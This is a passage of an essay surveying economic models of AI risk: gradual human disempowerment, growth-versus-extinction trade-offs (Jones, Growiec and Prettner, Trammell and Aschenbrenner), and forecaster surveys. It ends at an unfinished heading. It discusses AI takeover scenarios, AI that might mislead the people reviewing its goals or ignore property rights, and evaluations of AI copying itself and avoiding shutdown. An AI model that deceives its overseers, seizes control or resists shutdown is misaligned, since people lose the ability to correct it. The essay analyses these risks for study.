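Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that almost nobody fights back in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements and new political parties. Jedlička thinks the most disruptive events might come before advanced AI, because people will act on what they expect it to do, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

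This is a fair criticism of the smooth decline in the scenario, and it makes people seem unlikely to stay completely passive. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because people would have to resist while their labour still gave them leverage, and a violent struggle over AI would be dangerous in itself.

Another weakness is the evidence for falling wages. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the paper's only chart draws on one of several scenarios by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that scenario, useful tasks can only get so complex, so machines eventually do them all and the wage share collapses. In another, tasks can become more complex without limit, and people keep their share, at least at first.

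*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents a formal model that defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, including what AI workers earn. This share falls towards zero as AI labour grows. The result is close to an assumption, since the model has human wages decline exponentially as AI labour increases. The model also leaves out what people earn as owners. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, Stiefenhofer (2025) assumes less of the conclusion. In this model, if the cost of running AI rises less than in proportion to its scale, firms can accumulate AI without limit, which reduces wages and jobs.

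The model in Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, concerns decisions instead of income. It looks at "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question, and tracks how many humans they contain. A board of five that decides by majority makes a simple example:

| Board | Smallest winning groups | All human | All AI |
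|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 10 | 0 | 1 |

If AIs hold two seats on a five-member board, humans still have a majority, but they can overrule the AIs only if all three humans agree. With three seats, the AIs can decide everything without human votes. People can also lose control while holding all five seats if an AI system chooses which proposals reach the board.

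In Moon and Boudreaux's end point, a single group decides every question. A human dictator would fit that definition just as well as a set of AI systems, and many critics think a dictator is the more likely danger.

### Keeping capital and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they produce goes to the humans who own them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from copies could push those wages down to the cost of electricity, and governments could tax anything above that. Human owners would still decide what the economy produced, and they would influence culture as its main buyers.

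But most people own very little, so the essay predicts that power will become extremely concentrated among a few humans. It argues that there is no good reason to think this group would lose control too, provided its AI systems do what it wants and tell it the truth. As a guess, it puts outcomes in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

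This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate risk, but it gives little reassurance to anyone outside the ruling group. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if humans ran it. Small savers might also lose their share, because an index fund protects its holders only if the companies that come to dominate the economy sell shares to the public.

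Voters could spread the gains more widely. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporate identity for AI agents, answers the fear of disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. They could use those powers to tax capital and pay everyone an income. This argument is convincing for the early stages, while governments still depend on the public. For later stages, it comes close to assuming that elections will still matter, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue after they have lost their influence.

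### Machines with goals

All of these protections depend on machines doing what their owners and the law require. A steam engine could explode, but it had no objectives that could conflict with the mill owner's claim to the profit. AI agents pursue objectives over many steps and choose their own means, and their objectives may differ from those their developers intended.

Property rights protect people less against AI that acts as an agent than against AI used as a tool. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, which otherwise concerns taxes and incomes, considers a conflict between people and an AI economy over energy, land or minerals. A capable enough AI might ignore human property rights, take all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, possibly zero. The paper then assumes this will not happen, because no redistributive policy would survive it.

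Colonised peoples are the closest historical parallel. Many held land under their own laws and later under treaties, and lost it once colonisers controlled the courts and the army. Property rights last as long as the people or systems that enforce them have a reason to do so. If AI ran the police, the courts and the armed forces, whether people kept their property would depend on the AI's goals.

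The difference between tools and agents could also work in people's favour. Tractors could not care about the horses they replaced, but developers might build AI that cares about people and defends their interests better than human officials do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to let such a system make decisions could be a grave mistake.

### Work that stays human

Some economists doubt that human labour will lose its value. One reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or teach ten lessons in an hour, while a person can manage one of either. In the time it takes to teach one lesson, the AI could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. So it makes sense for the AI to write and the person to teach.

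Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If an hour of an AI's time costs $100 and it teaches a lesson in six minutes, the lesson costs $10, so a person who needs an hour to teach the same lesson can earn at most $10 an hour. If the AI's hour costs $1, the person can earn at most ten cents. Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it did not keep their work worth the cost of feeding them. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that readers raised this problem when he argued that advanced AI would not make labour worthless.

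People might also pay for human work because a human does it. By Baumol's argument, spending would shift towards such work as automated goods got cheaper. Albrecht calculates a minimum for workers' share of spending. Even if AI entirely took over 85% of the economy, and labour made up only 30% of the cost of the rest, workers would still receive 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

A mild taste for human work could in principle do far more. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, gives an example in which a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L is

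u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction and human work at most one. Prices follow the value of one more unit, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to 10K·e^(−K) and spending on human work to L·e^(−L), where K and L are the quantities of each. With L fixed at 1, human work receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Its share rises because people eventually have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing, while a concert is worth as much as before.

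Trammell concludes that labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero, even though wages may rise. Things other than human labour will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and minerals, and military power may be worth buying in any quantity if the largest army wins. Time is limited as well, so going to a concert will mean giving up an evening of much better machine-made entertainment.

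The disagreement between Albrecht and Trammell matters less for political influence than it might seem. Trammell notes that a labour share stuck below 5% would have much the same effect on who controls the future as a share of zero. Albrecht's 4.5% is a minimum, not a forecast, but it is enough only to refute the claim that human work would disappear. If workers produced a twentieth of output, a general strike would put little pressure on most governments.

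### Descendants with other values

Hanson answers the fear of replacement by arguing that advanced AIs would be humanity's descendants, and that descendants with different values have replaced every generation so far. A medieval monk would find much of modern life appalling, yet few people today consider the centuries since a catastrophe. If AIs eventually run the world according to values that today's humans do not share, that would, in his view, continue the same pattern faster.

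This reply covers a peaceful handover, but it does not excuse killing the people alive at the time. It also assumes that AIs would succeed us in the way our children do. Human values have changed a great deal, but every generation has inherited much the same body, with the same need for food, company and affection. AIs need not share any of that, and some might not be conscious. Whether such successors could carry on what matters about humanity is a question of moral philosophy that we cannot answer with growth data.

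Suppose two people think there is a 60% chance that, by 2200, AIs with unfamiliar values will peacefully control nearly all of the world's resources. One regards this as the permanent loss of humanity's prospects and so puts existential risk at 60% or more, while the other regards it as an ordinary succession and does not count it toward existential risk. Because they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, better forecasts of wages, growth or AI would not bring their estimates closer.

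## Models that weigh growth against extinction

Most economic models that weigh growth against extinction take the probability of a catastrophe as an input and calculate how high a probability people should accept in return for faster growth. If that threshold is 5%, someone who thinks the risk is 1% should go ahead with AI and someone who thinks it is 20% should refuse, but the result is no reason for either to change their estimate. In a smaller group of models, growth itself changes the hazard rate, so those models also bear on how likely a catastrophe is.

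### Trading lives for consumption

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by about 10% and carries a small chance, δ, of killing everyone. If people survive until they switch the AI off, they keep their higher consumption for good. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ · v < g

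Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones divides a standard $10 million value of life by 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year. Average American consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

With 10% growth and a hazard of 1% a year, the gain is 10% of a year's consumption and the loss is 6%, so this society should start. It should stop once v has risen to 10. If the hazard is 2%, the loss is 12% and it should never start. It should also refuse a 1% hazard if weak links limit growth to 5%. The decision therefore depends on small differences in the hazard, and Jones describes his two values for it as "completely made up".

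The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while a year of life is more enjoyable. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. When γ is 1, utility (the economist's measure of well-being) is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For v to rise from 6 to 10, the logarithm of consumption must then rise by 4, which makes people e^4, or about 55, times as rich. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and with a 1% annual hazard the chance of surviving that long is 67%.

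| Risk aversion | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

People with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, they would stop using the AI after four and a half years.

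### Why infinite consumption buys so little

When risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, Jones's utility function is

u = 7 − 1/c

Utility is 6 at today's consumption, 6.9 at ten times that level, and 7 at infinite consumption. The last step adds only 0.1 because people with ten times today's consumption already have nearly all the utility that consumption can provide.

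Suppose people must choose between today's consumption forever, which has a utility of 6, and a gamble that leads either to infinite consumption, with a utility of 7, or to extinction, with a utility of 0. If the risk of extinction is δ, they should gamble only if (1 − δ) × 7 is more than 6, so the risk must be below one in seven, or about 14%. In Jones's second model, people who refuse AI still get richer at 2% a year, so they have less to gain from the gamble, and the threshold falls to 7%.

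In this second model, extinction is a one-off risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Jones can therefore calculate the largest risk worth taking without estimating the actual risk. He does so for an economy that grows at 10% a year and for one that reaches infinite consumption immediately.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
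|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If utility were exactly logarithmic, any chance of survival above zero would justify a gamble on infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and most estimates of risk aversion are above 1. But those estimates come from ordinary choices, such as how much people save or what financial risks they take, and nobody has observed people choosing between higher consumption and the survival of humanity.

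### How longer lives change the answer

The two right-hand columns assume that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This assumption raises thresholds of 2–7% to more than 25%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person who avoids cancer gains years of life, and the ceiling on the benefit of consumption does not reduce that gain.

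Longer lives have a large effect on the acceptable risk even if AI does nothing for consumption. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year and adds a 1% death rate, for a total of 2%. A steady stream of well-being worth 1 a year then has a present value of 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate reduces the total to 1.5% and raises the value to about 67. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, people in this model should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction to halve the death rate.

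This comparison assumes that AI is the only way to get longer lives and that people must adopt it now or never. If waiting ten years would make the same medical gains available safely, then by the same arithmetic waiting would be worth about 64, compared with 67 for getting the gains immediately. The acceptable risk of going ahead now would fall from 25% to about 4.5%. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. But people who are old or ill would lose the most by waiting, so the case for speed is much stronger for them than for a healthy child.

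### Putting a budget on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones does not rely on this comparison, because nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up.

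His second argument is that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than America's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over ten to twenty years, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. The calculation counts only people alive now.

People would pay that much only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones's model also allows for less effective spending. In his baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives budgets from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5%, if people also value a future generation as large as the present one.

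Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, generally because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These budgets look too high by Jones's valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, and in the baseline it lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The budgets are probably too high because the March 2025 draft measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year's consumption. The same mismatch would inflate the simulation results.

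The simpler argument holds despite this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Jones has no data on whether safety research can do that, and his figures for how effective the spending would be are assumptions.

### Acceleration or extinction

Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, argues that transformative AI will either greatly accelerate human civilisation or end it. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, later developed the idea with Klaus Prettner. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which first circulated in 2025, explain why they expect explosive growth and extreme danger to arrive together:

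1. Growth stays limited as long as people must do some essential part of the work.
2. Management, politics and military command are essential, and people do them slowly.
3. An economic explosion therefore requires AI to take over those decisions as well. Competition pushes firms and governments to allow it.
4. People can't take the power back afterwards, because AI improves much faster than they do. The outcome then depends on the AI's goals.

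Step 3 is the weakest. Shareholders control companies without making or even seeing most of the decisions, because they can replace the managers. People might likewise leave nearly all decisions to AI and review its goals once a year, which would not slow production much. Growiec and Prettner could answer that an AI far more capable than its reviewers would mislead those reviewers, but the growth model does not establish this.

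Their scenarios also leave more room than a choice between acceleration and extinction. Transformative AI might not arrive, or it might arrive without taking over, and neither outcome in their account carries any risk of extinction from AI. Growth would be ordinary in the first case and somewhat faster in the second. With an AI takeover, the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

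p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄]

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare. The last term, p₄, is the chance that an AI with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways a takeover could kill people. The AI's goal might be unrelated to people, or its definition of human welfare might omit a necessity such as fresh water. The AI might promote something lethal, such as a bacterium useful for producing energy. The side effects of rapid growth could build up unnoticed. The AI could also stop working after people had lost the ability to run the economy themselves.

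The table shows four of their nine illustrative scenarios. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the chance of a takeover that leads to explosive growth and leaves people safe.

| Scenario | Arrives | Takes over | Bad goals | Cannot correct goals | Doom | Safe explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10.5% |
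| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2% |

The first three scenarios have similar chances of doom, but the chance of a safe explosion is about ten times as high in the third as in the first. Someone deciding whether to build AI would need to know the chances of both outcomes.

### Why the thresholds differ so much

Growiec and Prettner ask what extinction risk a benevolent planner, an imaginary decision-maker acting for all humanity, would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its results table shows 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

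With risk aversion of 2, the acceptable immediate risk falls to about 0.001%. Jones's threshold for the same risk aversion is 4.9%, even though he assumes growth of only 10%. The gap comes mostly from the value of life assumed in each model. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, to match what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead fix the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. The table shows the value of life this implies and how the thresholds would change with Jones's value.

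| Risk aversion | Threshold in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Threshold if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 8% |

Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption. A person who did would give up almost everything to avoid tiny risks, such as the risk of crossing a road. The thresholds in the last column are more believable, and they weaken the claim that a planner with realistic preferences would tolerate almost no risk. But many worried experts put the risk of extinction at least that high.

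### Where the probabilities come from

The extinction probabilities in these models are assumptions, not estimates from economic data. Jones made up the yearly hazards in his first model. For the spending model, he chose a cautious baseline of 1%, which is below the typical answer in surveys of AI researchers. Growiec and Prettner write that nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities in their formula. They chose numbers that roughly reproduce the overall estimates of public figures such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and they warn against attributing the individual probabilities to those people.

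Splitting an estimate into four parts can help people find where they disagree, but it adds no evidence if someone picks the parts to match a total they already have. To support any of the four numbers, a forecaster needs evidence about that step, such as data on how often AI systems in training develop goals their makers did not intend.

The models are more useful for testing whether someone's views are consistent. A person who thinks AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, has risk aversion of 2 and expects no medical gains should oppose building it on Jones's figures, even if it would bring infinite wealth. If that person supports AI anyway, they are probably counting on longer lives after all, believe someone else will build it, or are indifferent to risk in a way few people are.

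### How growth could make the world safer

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, proposed that existential risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument on a simpler model. They assume that some dangerous technology already exists, so stagnation is not safe.

The danger from technology that people already have builds up over time, like the danger from asteroids, so moving on to safer technology twice as fast roughly halves the total risk. A world that stopped partway would face the same hazard every year, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Moving faster helps only if later technology is safer, and if the yearly hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

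Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might fall with this hazard function:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. They consume a share x of that amount and give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like disease monitoring or by banning profitable but dangerous products. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2.

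Doubling technology while x stays the same doubles the hazard. But if people keep their old level of consumption and put all the new capacity into safety, x halves, and the hazard becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half what it was. Whenever β is larger than α, technological progress lets people become safer without consuming less.

At first it is best for people to spend nothing on safety, because they are poor enough that extra consumption matters a great deal and the future they would protect is less valuable than it will be later. The hazard therefore rises with technology. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, and they would lose more if they went extinct. At some point they start giving up consumption for safety, and from then on the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality followed the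 same path as countries developed.

In the simulation, technology grows at 2% a year. The hazard is 0.1% in 2024 and peaks around 2050. In the long run, consumption grows at only 0.8% a year because most of the gains from technology go into safety, and the hazard falls by about 0.4% of its value each year. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 is about 65%.

Like Jones's hazards, that 65% is not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the 0.1% from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change, and they chose other values partly to make the curve easy to see. Their more general result is that people who follow the best possible policy have some chance of surviving forever only if γ, their risk aversion, is above 1. If it is 1 or lower, they keep finding consumption too attractive, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.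 A high γ therefore makes people both refuse Jones's gamble and buy enough safety to have a chance of surviving.

In this model, faster growth lowers the total risk under four conditions:

- The danger comes from having certain technologies, and developing them quickly adds none.
- Protective technologies speed up as much as dangerous ones.
- The hazard is already on course to fall towards zero.
- Governments demand more safety as people get richer.

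Even when all four hold, the benefit of a modest acceleration is small. A sudden jump of ten years' progress in 2024 would raise the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. The benefit also depends on stricter future regulation, so the model does not support combining rapid AI development with permanently light rules.

### When speed is the danger

AI puts the first condition in doubt. If a new generation of AI appears every two years, and a serious fault takes one year of use to discover, developers can fix the fault before they build the next system. If generations are six months apart, two more will have appeared by the time anyone discovers the fault. The same inventions in the same order could therefore be more dangerous if they came faster.

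Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second hazard function includes the speed of technological progress, raised to a power ζ (zeta), as a factor. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ.

| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total risk from the same inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
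| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

Jones's first model belongs in the middle row, where each invention carries a fixed risk, like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The only way to avoid that risk is to stop before the next invention. The example of the undiscovered fault belongs in the bottom row.

Policy can offset some of this. Once people are giving up consumption for safety, faster progress makes them give up more. With the values from the main simulation, a brief acceleration then lowers total risk for any ζ below 5. This high limit depends on each safety measure working against every current danger at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that monitoring waste water for new diseases works this way, since one system can catch an outbreak from any laboratory. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Testing AI models looks more like the equipment case, since every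 new model needs its own tests.

A revised version of the paper appeared in December 2025. According to its abstract, printed in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". Growth can be too fast if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's business essay *Strategy* (2026).

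Growing faster than today could reduce total risk even if explosive growth would increase it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at today's speed the world faces a 4% risk from technologies it already has and a 1% risk from rushing new ones. Going s times as fast divides the first risk by s and multiplies the second by s. The total is then 5% at today's speed, 4% at double speed and 10.4% at ten times the speed. Nobody has measured either risk, so the best speed for AI could be well above or below the current one.

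The second condition, that protective technologies keep pace, is also doubtful. Courts, treaties and elections take time, and AI may not speed them up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. In that example, humanity can survive if technology advances slowly enough, but an acceleration makes a catastrophe certain.

Competition threatens the fourth condition. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, a commenter objected that governments may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. This objection is strong when applied to AI, because a country that gives up consumption for safety bears the whole cost, shares the benefit with the world, and may fall behind a rival. Wealth makes safety more affordable but does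 not solve that problem.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Whether a race to build AI would reverse the result depends on how long the race lasts, since richer and more cautious governments might still negotiate limits later.

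### Discounting and future people

Another commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100. Whether growth raises or lowers total risk can depend on the time span. A LessWrong review, *book review existential risk and growth*, illustrates the theory with a yearly chance of nuclear war that stays at 0.2% in a stagnant world. In a growing world, it rises to 0.8% for a time and then falls to 0.05%.

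If the dangerous period lasts 50 years, the chance of nuclear war in those years is 33% with growth and 10% without it. Over 500 years, the chance is 46% with growth and 63% without it. People alive now would bear the extra risk, while most of the benefit would go to people born later. Anyone who heavily discounts the future, or counts only people alive now, should therefore prefer no growth unless faster growth makes their own lives much better or longer.

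Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the highest extinction risk that Jones's model finds acceptable. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, and risk aversion is 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would count as a greater loss and ordinary growth would eventually have made people rich anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

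The second result looks absurd, and it comes from how Jones counts people. Births continue at the same rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting the extra people account for most of the total well-being. Jones shows that the acceptable risk can be high even without permanent population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, a planner who simply adds up well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%. Someone who cares mainly that humanity continues, and less about how many people are alive at once, would reject both figures.

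Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. But if only 10% die, the survivors can have children and rebuild, and Jones acknowledges that many people would want to be more cautious about extinction for that reason.

Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that expecting a catastrophe may make people less willing to prevent one. Someone who thinks the world will probably end within twenty years has less reason to pay now for benefits that would arrive in fifty.

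### Who takes the gamble

No actual planner weighs everyone's interests, and people would disagree about Jones's gamble partly because their incomes differ. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average American income, 6 to the average American and 13 to someone with twice the average. If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 2% annual risk of extinction, the poorest of the three should accept the gamble and the other two should refuse. Much of the world's population is far poorer than all three, so a global vote might favour more risk than an American one.

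Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to go ahead with transformative AI. They think these people are unusually willing to take risks, and that competition may push even the cautious ones to proceed. A company that builds a more powerful system keeps much of the profit if the system works, while everyone on Earth shares the loss if it goes wrong. Jones concludes that without intervention, the companies will almost certainly make decisions that are bad for society, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

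## Evidence from forecasters and financial markets

The models in the last section depend on how fast the economy would grow with advanced AI and how likely AI is to kill everyone. Nobody can measure either directly, but forecasters give opinions on both in surveys, and investors may reveal something about both through their trades. If the people who expect the fastest growth also expect catastrophe, growth forecasts might be evidence about risk.

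### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public about their expectations for the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

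Respondents divided their probability among scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can do basic chores. In the rapid scenario, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario 47% on average and the rapid one 14%. The combined 61% was close to the totals for AI experts (62%), the public (59%) and superforecasters (55%), so the groups hardly disagreed about how capable AI would become.

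Economists did not expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. Their median growth forecast to 2050 was 2.5% a year, or 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Their 80% range for that scenario was 1% to 7%, which implies about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario has growth of 15% in 2030, far above that range.

These are low figures for a world in which robots outperform people at nearly all physical work. The economists' reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. The economists expected larger effects on workers, forecasting that in the rapid scenario the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050.

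### Whether growth and danger go together

Some of the economists listed existential risk, social collapse and war, along with people leaving the workforce, as things that could affect GDP growth in the rapid scenario. An economist who came to fear AI more might therefore lower their growth forecast, even if they feared AI because they thought it would be extremely capable. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote mostly about scientific breakthroughs. Some of them added that American GDP might stop meaning much, because economic activity could move into space or the United States might no longer exist.

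None of the surveys discussed here reports the correlation between each respondent's growth forecast and estimate of extinction risk, but comparisons between professions suggest that the correlation is positive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) write in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that most economists have been less inclined to expect transformative AI soon, less optimistic that it would accelerate growth, and less worried that it could end humanity.

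That pattern could arise just because both beliefs depend on whether powerful AI arrives at all. Suppose one person puts the chance of transformative AI this century at 80% and another puts it at 10%. Both think that, if it comes, it has a 50% chance of causing explosive growth and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first person's overall estimates are then 40% for explosive growth and 8% for catastrophe, while the second's are 5% and 1%. Both estimates are higher for the first person, even though the two agree about the technology's likely effects. A survey could avoid this problem by asking how likely extinction would be if the rapid scenario happened, as the institute did for growth.

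The institute had already studied why people disagree about the danger. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters spent four months assessing existential and catastrophic risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). A follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 sceptics and worriers. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worriers' was 20%.

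Neither the sceptics nor the worriers changed their forecasts much during the project. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one of the twenty percentage points between them. Their forecasts of severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worriers. That suggests much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would transform the world. Growth forecasters also disagree about this, though a slow transformation can still cause severe harm.

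### How much past errors should count

Superforecasters had the best record on other subjects, but they have done badly on AI. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

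Some forecasts were far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate the result. By October, it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast was also too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

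Forecasters did better on some tests in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, though forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. The misses Todd lists are also less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. Anyone who guessed wrong about that would have been wrong about many tests at once.

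So far, AI has not had a large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most of the cautious forecasters expected. The cautious forecasters' record is therefore a reason to expect more capable AI than they do, but not much more growth. If the economists doubled their 14% chance of rapid progress and kept their growth forecast for each scenario, their overall forecast would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.7%.

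Superforecasters who thought the risk of extinction from AI was tiny because AI would improve slowly should now raise their estimates, but those who thought so because people would keep control of AI, however capable it became, have no such reason to raise theirs. None of the forecasts that Todd scored was about control.

### Why interest rates could rise with either belief

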